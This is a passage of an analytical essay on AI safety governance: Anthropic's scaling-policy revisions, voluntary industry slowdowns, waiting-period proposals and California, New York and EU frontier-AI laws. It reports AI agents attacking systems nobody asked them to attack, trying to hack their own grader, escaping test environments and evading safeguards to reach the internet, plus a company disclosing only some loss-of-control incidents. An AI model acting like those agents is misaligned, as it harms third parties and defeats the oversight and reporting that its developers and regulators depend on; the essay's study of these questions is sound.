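A change made the same month also shows how loosely the policy bound Anthropic. Version 2.2, effective on 14 May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger. That may be right, but a company that can relax a requirement shortly before it takes effect has less reason to prepare to meet it.

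Anthropic also broke its rules by accident. In a 2024 review still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, so the tests might have understated what the models could do. A more serious lapse was a gap in its classifiers that no one there had noticed for eleven months, which the company disclosed in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). No penalty would have prevented this lapse, but an outside inspector might have found it sooner.

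### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

One of Anthropic's reasons was that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish, so evidence like this was never going to persuade other companies to stop.

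Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and had come to care more about competitiveness. Some of the safeguards it expected to need were beyond what any single company could achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Another reason, according to Karnofsky, is that the old rules rewarded the wrong conclusion. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Meeting the security standard by then would have required a pause, potentially of years, so everyone judging whether a model had crossed a threshold knew that a "yes" could stop the company. The bargaining experiments with the Texas lawsuit suggest that such an incentive can bias even honest people toward the reading of ambiguous evidence that suits them.

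On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its policy's threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. It published a report on that risk anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the threshold.

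Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the reasoning of version 3.0, puts most weight on an argument about competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This could happen, but it isn't true of races in general. In Gan's main example, a lab that slows down alone still lowers the risk, because its rivals slow down a little too. Anthropic's conclusion depends on its safety research being unusually valuable and needing the newest models, both of which a company in its position is likely to believe.

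### What replaced it

Version 3.0, effective on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that every developer of models that can dramatically speed up AI research make a strong argument that even state-backed thieves and the developer's own chief executive could not use those models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard by itself.

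Anthropic has replaced the pause with public documents. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. At least one outside reviewer must see the full report and comment publicly if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions.

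Anthropic has met some of these goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers almost three months before its January 2027 target. But Anthropic set this goal itself, with a technical path already in mind, and also judged whether it had been met.

Anthropic claimed in its February 2026 risk report that the risk from automated research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined this claim and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic was not yet required to have the report reviewed.

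Anthropic made four further revisions by July. Version 3.1 made clear that the company could still pause whenever it thought it should. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, demand an outside review. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 required the company to disclose every redaction, but cut the minimum number of employees entitled to read the full Risk Report from all regular staff to 200. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

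### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the new policy contains what is left of the pause. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Carlsmith calls this burning a lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

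Neither promise applies when rivals are close behind and careless, which is when a race is most dangerous. Nor does either apply when Anthropic doesn't know whether its rivals' safeguards are adequate. If four rivals were each independently 90% likely to have adequate safeguards, the chance that all four did would be only 66%, which is hardly strong evidence. Anthropic now has no obligation to delay when it is in doubt about rivals, whereas under the 2024 version its safeguards stayed in place.

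OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their policies depend on what competitors do, OpenAI in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| | When the company may do less | What it must do then |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, 2023** | Extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor | Consult government authorities and explain its reasons publicly as far as possible |
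| **Anthropic, 2024** | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| **Google DeepMind, 2025** | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Nothing specified |
| **OpenAI, 2025** | A rival has confirmed high-risk capabilities without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
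| **Anthropic, 2026** | Unless it clearly leads or all relevant rivals are demonstrably safe | Explain its decision in a Risk Report |

OpenAI's clause is the best designed of these. It requires OpenAI to confirm, not just suspect, that a rival has been careless, and to stay more protective than that rival, which is meant to stop companies from undercutting each other. If one company's safeguards fell from 100 to 50 on some scale, a rival with this clause would have to stay above 50, and the first company, if it had the same clause, could not then undercut the rival.

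If companies adjust their safeguards to match each other's, those safeguards can still decline gradually, as contributions did in the public goods games. If each of two companies overrates its own safeguards by 10%, ten rounds of adjustment would lower the level of safeguards from 50 to 19, while each company believed it had been the more careful one throughout. A third party therefore has to measure the safeguards.

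### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't share them. He conceded that people could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". He said a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals.

Many people had understood otherwise, with good reason. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were very clear and that anyone who missed them could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in advance. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay by an early advocate of such policies, listed a higher chance of a pause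 among their benefits but warned that they were no substitute for regulation.

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when deciding where to work and whom to support. He thinks this will make other promises harder to believe, including any between companies and governments. But he thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, because he thinks breaking a commitment openly shows more integrity than breaking it quietly just before a launch. Habryka agrees that Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy, and that those who break promises should still be held accountable.

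Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They see three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept the promise and paused, but then it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception for rivals, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which they think was best. They value the Risk Reports especially because the reports cover some models that the public can't use.

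They also argue that a company that stopped work at great expense would have shown that it took the danger seriously, and might have moved governments to act. A company that reports an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will not have that effect, and other companies may copy the retreat without copying the reports. If the problem is one of collective action, they argue, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation than it was.

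Dropping the commitment to pause openly was clearly better than breaching it silently, but the commitment still failed. It lasted 29 months and ended before it had forced a pause. In Han and colleagues' commitment model, promises work because breaking them brings a penalty. Anthropic's penalty was some bad headlines and the loss of trust among people who had mostly been its supporters.

### The threshold arrives

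Under its new policy, Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research crossed if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and if the trend looks likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At twice that pace, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain.

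In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of about 76 times instead of 81, and no existing test could reliably distinguish the two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the review, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it had been crossed by early November.

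On 10 November, Anthropic reported in a document for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

This is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Once a "yes" no longer meant a pause, Anthropic was willing to say yes early, based on a forecast. But the rules on what a company must tell investors may have done more than the policy to produce the statement. The declaration also required little sacrifice. It commits Anthropic to security research, fuller records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and outside review, but not to slowing down unless it can tell that it is well ahead, or that all its close rivals have strong safeguards and its own fall short of theirs.

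Outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, and states are reluctant to admit inspectors for the same one. But a rival deciding whether to match Anthropic's restraint would have to take Anthropic's word.

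### How companies kept their other promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments.

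OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. The study could count only what companies had made public, so a zero means that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its promise. The company may still have protected its models, and some companies may have good reasons not to disclose their security measures.

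Companies made more demanding commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Twenty eventually signed. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. One of them, xAI, had only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

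Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a level of capability at which the company would stop development. The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and the criteria are stricter than anything the companies signed. But the Seoul promise has little value if a company's framework never specifies when to stop, because the company then cannot break it.

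Anthropic's 2023 policy was one of the few to specify this. Its replacement is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, because it lets the company deploy a model it considers high-risk if the model would add little to the risk already posed by rivals' models.

### Motive, judgement and competition

Self-interest explains part of Anthropic's record. It kept the safeguards it could afford and gave up the promise that might have made it lose the race. It had gained recruits and goodwill from people who thought the promise was firm, and had done little to correct them. But a company that cared only about profit would probably not have activated expensive safeguards on ambiguous evidence, or published a 186-page report admitting to a lapse nobody else had found.

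Misjudgement is better documented, because the people involved admit it. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". Karnofsky thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that models would cross early enough that serious risk could still be prevented, but late enough to convince the world. Some outsiders predicted the result from the start. If Anthropic had asked one of them in 2023 to write the strongest case against the policy, a step the bargaining experiments support, it might have made a more modest promise.

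Anthropic attributes the change to competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy's promise to wait when Anthropic is clearly in the lead supports his explanation, because a company that simply disliked waiting would have left it out. But the 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without them. The rewrite added the freedom to cross the threshold first, when rivals are behind but nobody is sure how far. Competitive pressure is strongest in that situation, and so is the temptation to misjudge the gap.

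The people who could hold Anthropic to its policy have little experience of doing so. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This gives real power to people who don't profit from going faster. Yet Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used its new right to demand an outside review of the August report. Madison would have asked what the trustees stood to gain by demanding one.

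Anthropic can still choose restraint that its policy doesn't require. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

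## The voluntary slowdown of autumn 2026

The release pause was part of a slowdown that Amodei had been urging since September. Leaders of rival companies publicly agreed with him, and forecasters have estimated how much time some of the resulting measures would gain. Autumn 2026 is therefore an unusually good test of what AI companies will do when nobody can force them.

### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

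*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building the next ones. Amodei thinks this loop, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asks every company to act as if the incident had happened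 to it, since Anthropic and others had experienced milder ones. This is sensible advice, given that people in the bargaining experiments expected bias in their opponents but not in themselves.

Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models were so weak then that studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

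His plan starts with evaluators embedded at every leading company. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The evaluators are the only part Anthropic committed to on its own. They make a slowdown easier to verify, but admitting them doesn't itself slow development.

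### Agreement between rivals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied within about a day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Outsiders could later check whether OpenAI kept that promise. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right," which did not commit xAI to anything.

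Altman soon went further. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted that shifting focus to safety would have a downside, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that pacing is not the same as stopping, and that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress.

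In a stag hunt, this kind of agreement should be valuable, because each side needs to believe that the other will hold back. But the companies could not safely meet and settle on a speed, because competitors who agree to delay their products may break the antitrust laws that forbid cartels. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver. Constantin points out that the European Union has no equivalent, since it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

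Antitrust law may be blocking the easiest remedy available, since talking alone greatly improved cooperation in Ostrom's experiments. But the law exists because companies that talk to each other often do so at their customers' expense, and an agreement to go slowly would also protect today's leading companies from having to outdo each other. A waiver would be safer if it covered only discussions of safety and required the companies to publish what they agreed.

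### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the meeting. The accord has four layers of oversight, which combine internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny.

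Several layers can catch many more lapses than one layer can. If each layer independently missed one lapse in five, only one in 625 would get past all four. But only the audit is external. If the other three layers missed the same lapses, perhaps because everybody inside the company wanted to launch on time, one in 25 would get through.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, writes that it creates no legally binding rules. It concerns controls rather than speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

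Trump also backed building more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. In Ostrom's experiments, players with more tokens to invest broke their promises more often. Companies will probably find an agreement to be careful harder to keep if each has much more computing power.

At least two signatories have since acted in line with the accord, but both had other reasons. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised before the accord existed. OpenAI tightened its security after one of its own models got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, which would be a better test of its value.

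### OpenAI's pause in September

After that breach, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 23 October the company said it had resumed internal use of its most advanced systems and their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It had barred these models from internet access during training.

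The pause lasted about three to seven weeks, depending on when in September it began. It is good evidence that companies in a race can stop. OpenAI had close competitors, no law required it to stop, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

But this pause was easier than the ones Amodei wants. A specific failure had just occurred, so nobody had to rely on a forecast to justify it. The remedy was also fairly clear, and OpenAI could decide for itself when it had finished. A company that pauses because it doesn't know how to control its next model has no obvious point to resume.

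### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no new incident had prompted it to do so. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

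Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from teams that make models more capable. The pause in general releases that Eadicicco describes is to last until Anthropic has better filters against misuse. It protects the public from people who would abuse the models, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from using them to build their successors.

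A fourth measure addresses that problem directly. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the wait is experimental and that Amodei considers it a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

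None of these measures depends on what rivals do, and they go beyond what Anthropic had to do under the policy it adopted after dropping its promise to pause. But the company can reverse each of them whenever it likes. Outsiders would also find the training delay hard to check, because it is a delay relative to Anthropic's own schedule, and a company that was running late anyway could make the same announcement. Embedded evaluators could settle whether the delay is real if they saw the earlier plans and could publish what they found.

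### OpenAI's answer

Hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. Their proposals differed in part from Anthropic's. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the leading companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. To pass each limit, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

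OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. If it improved to one in eight, its perplexity would fall to 8. Everyone can calculate perplexity the same way from the same text, which makes it attractive as a common standard.

How well a model predicts text is a less convincing measure of danger, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks without improving its predictions. A company that wanted to stay within a limit might therefore put more effort into that kind of training. The rule would also need other tests, run by someone outside the company.

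Constantin notes that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This is a strong statement of intent, but without a first limit nobody can tell which actions would go against it.

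OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from being left behind. Its proposal is therefore a conditional commitment, and getting every developer to agree will be difficult. Altman had already presented three pacing proposals to OpenAI's employees in October. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon find it hard to pace the technology at all, let alone together with other developers.

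### How much time the measures gain

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effects. He finds that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. A waiting period postpones them much longer if it applies to every new model.

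| Length of waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Repeated waits add up. Suppose, for simplicity, that each new model requires 100 days of research at today's speed and doubles the speed of research once the company starts using it. With a 14-day wait, researchers keep using the previous model for two weeks at half the speed they could have had, so they lose seven days each time.

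| | Finished without a wait | Finished with a 14-day wait | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new model | Day 100 | Day 100 | None |
| Second | Day 150 | Day 157 | 7 days |
| Third | Day 175 | Day 189 | 14 days |
| Fourth | Day 187.5 | Day 208.5 | 21 days |

This is probably why Lifland's two milestones differ. AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work arrives later than AI that can automate AI research, so more waits have accumulated by then. A fixed wait also matters more as research accelerates. Without the wait, the fourth model in the example would take only 12.5 days, less than the wait itself.

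The training delay happens only once, and Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. In the same simplified arithmetic, using a new model 42 days late sets research back by 42 × (1 − 1/*k*) days, where *k* is how many times faster research goes with the model. A loss of two to three days would mean that the new model speeds up research by only about 5% to 8%. In reality, the loss may be small partly because a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that starts in November, which makes up some of the lost time.

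Gould and Bostock, using the same group's model, estimate that a 14-day wait gains 37 days and a 60-day wait gains 126. These figures are closer to Lifland's for the later milestone, but the agreement adds little confidence because both estimates would be wrong if the model were. Lifland also stresses that his figures are medians of wide ranges.

His 14-day estimate also depends on generous assumptions. He assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027, covers every incremental improvement, and stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. If a rival is two weeks behind and doesn't wait, a four-week delay at Anthropic postpones the milestone for the world by only two weeks, because the rival gets there first.

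These gains are small by Amodei's standard. He hoped for an extra year or two, and four weeks is about 8% of one year. Even the longer waiting period, which he recommends as a legal requirement, would gain less than half a year.

The safety work also matters, and one hundred people working for six weeks do about eleven and a half person-years of it. If they find a serious flaw in how Anthropic trains its models, the training delay could be worth far more than three days. Nobody has estimated how likely this is, so the two-to-three-day figure is best read as the effect on the speed of progress, not on the risk.

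### Waiting without cheating

A company could weaken a waiting period without openly breaking it. If the wait applied only to models at least 10% more capable than the one before, on some agreed scale, a developer could make ten successive improvements of 5% each and raise capability by 63% without ever waiting.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on LessWrong, offers a way around this. It compares each new version with the last model that completed a wait. The second 5% improvement would then trigger one, because the two together come to just over 10%.

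Under this proposal, a developer sends an outside auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. A waiting period begins when the auditor receives it, and until that period ends the developer may use that version only for safety testing. The wait could start at 10 days and rise to 90, since faults that emerge only over long tasks or in large groups of agents take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to stop a harmful model that was already loose.

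The developer may continue training the model while it waits. If the wait stopped training too, the author argues, developers would submit fewer versions for testing and save up improvements in method to use all at once afterwards. This is a good example of a rule designed for people who may look for loopholes, without accusing them of bad faith. The rule still relies on the developer to submit the right versions, so the auditor would need to see what the company's researchers were using.

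### Whether restraint pulled rivals along

Amodei expects visible restraint to spread through the race to the top, which he considers a strong and underrated influence on rivals.

The events of that autumn offer some support for this. OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators in about a day and published its own proposal within hours of Anthropic's November measures. But the timing is limited evidence of influence. Altman said in September that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested shared limits a week before the November essays. Both companies had also seen the same frightening incidents, so they might have reached similar conclusions independently.

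Employees may have pushed both companies toward the slowdown. In July, according to Constantin, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI had joined the calls for shared action. An open letter quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* asked governments to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. This fits Amodei's idea that skilled workers can reward responsible companies, but it also means the chief executives were partly following their employees.

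Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less impressed by the strategy because Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to have the most influence, which makes others race too. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think getting rivals to copy them justifies the added speed. He also worries that applicants may say what they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits value.

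His argument is strongest against staying in the lead, the part of the strategy that has serious drawbacks. Amodei concedes that a company that has fallen behind can still influence others, though less strongly. If the loss of influence is small, Anthropic could slow down much more and keep most of the benefit.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, thinks the companies shouldn't set the pace at all. Anthropic's waiting period illustrates the problem, since Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry but Anthropic has chosen 14 for itself. A reasonable explanation is that a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, while a common rule affects everyone. But the public bears much of the risk and has no say in the choice between two weeks and three months.

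This objection applies even if every chief executive is sincere, because the people who judge whether January is soon enough will have a stake in the answer. Landymore makes a cruder version of the point about Altman, who runs one of the largest AI companies yet worries publicly that AI is advancing too fast.

Lifland would go much further than either company. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the United States' lead over China allows. He therefore wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

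Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Much of the disagreement over a pause is about how long the safety research will take. The American lead might cover a year or two of research, but no lead would cover ten years, even if American companies carried out the slowdown honestly.

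The White House has a different objection. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. If this is right, the United States could lose those benefits to China by slowing down, even if doing so prevents some accidents. The argument is reasonable for ordinary commercial AI but much weaker for systems that their makers cannot control, because the country that builds them first might not get the benefits.

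The administration doesn't treat AI purely as a race either. Amodei credits it with arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, but it could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Countries intending to negotiate a slowdown would also need such a channel before they had much reason to trust each other.

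## Binding rules for AI developers, and regulators who can also fail

The White House accord and Anthropic's waiting period last only as long as the companies want them to. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that apply to frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable models) whether or not their chief executives are worried. But these laws mostly require each company to write and follow its own safety rules, so much still depends on what the companies choose to promise.

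### Three sets of rules

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers must post a report before releasing a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk. These assessments cover models that a company uses internally, and the state keeps them confidential.

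New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar to SB 53 in many ways. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and large developers must also register with a new state office. The public can report incidents to that office but cannot read the companies' reports, and the act does not give anyone a right to sue.

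The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties bind anyone who sells a covered model in the EU. For the most capable models, signatories must write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report before launch, and they must normally bring in outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

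| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Who checks** | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | New AI office and attorney general | AI Office |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
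| **Whistleblowers** | Special protection for staff who work on the gravest risks | General labour law | General whistleblower directive |

SB 53 forbids companies from punishing these staff for reporting a serious danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report it internally. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers removed contractors from this protection late in the process. That matters because companies often hire outsiders to test their models. New York's general labour law does protect independent contractors.

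### What still rests on trust

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions, and gives the government some ways to check them. The evidence this produces can then inform stricter laws.

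This is a reasonable way to learn about a new technology, but it gives developers a reason to promise less. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework but not for setting itself an easy standard. The company that promises most therefore runs the greatest risk of a fine, and a company that acted only from self-interest, like Hume's knave, would promise very little.

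The fines are also small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than California's maximum for one violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, about a week's revenue for the same company. The EU's 3% comes to about eleven days' revenue however large the company is.

Another late change in California limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. In New York, too, losing control of a model counts as an incident in its own right only if somebody dies or is injured. Developers might therefore not report a model that escaped without hurting anyone, although regulators could learn from such a near miss before someone is hurt.

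The EU has a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty to report depends on one contested definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software package service RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian health portal in June. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be partly to blame.

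### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment, and that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

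OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack.

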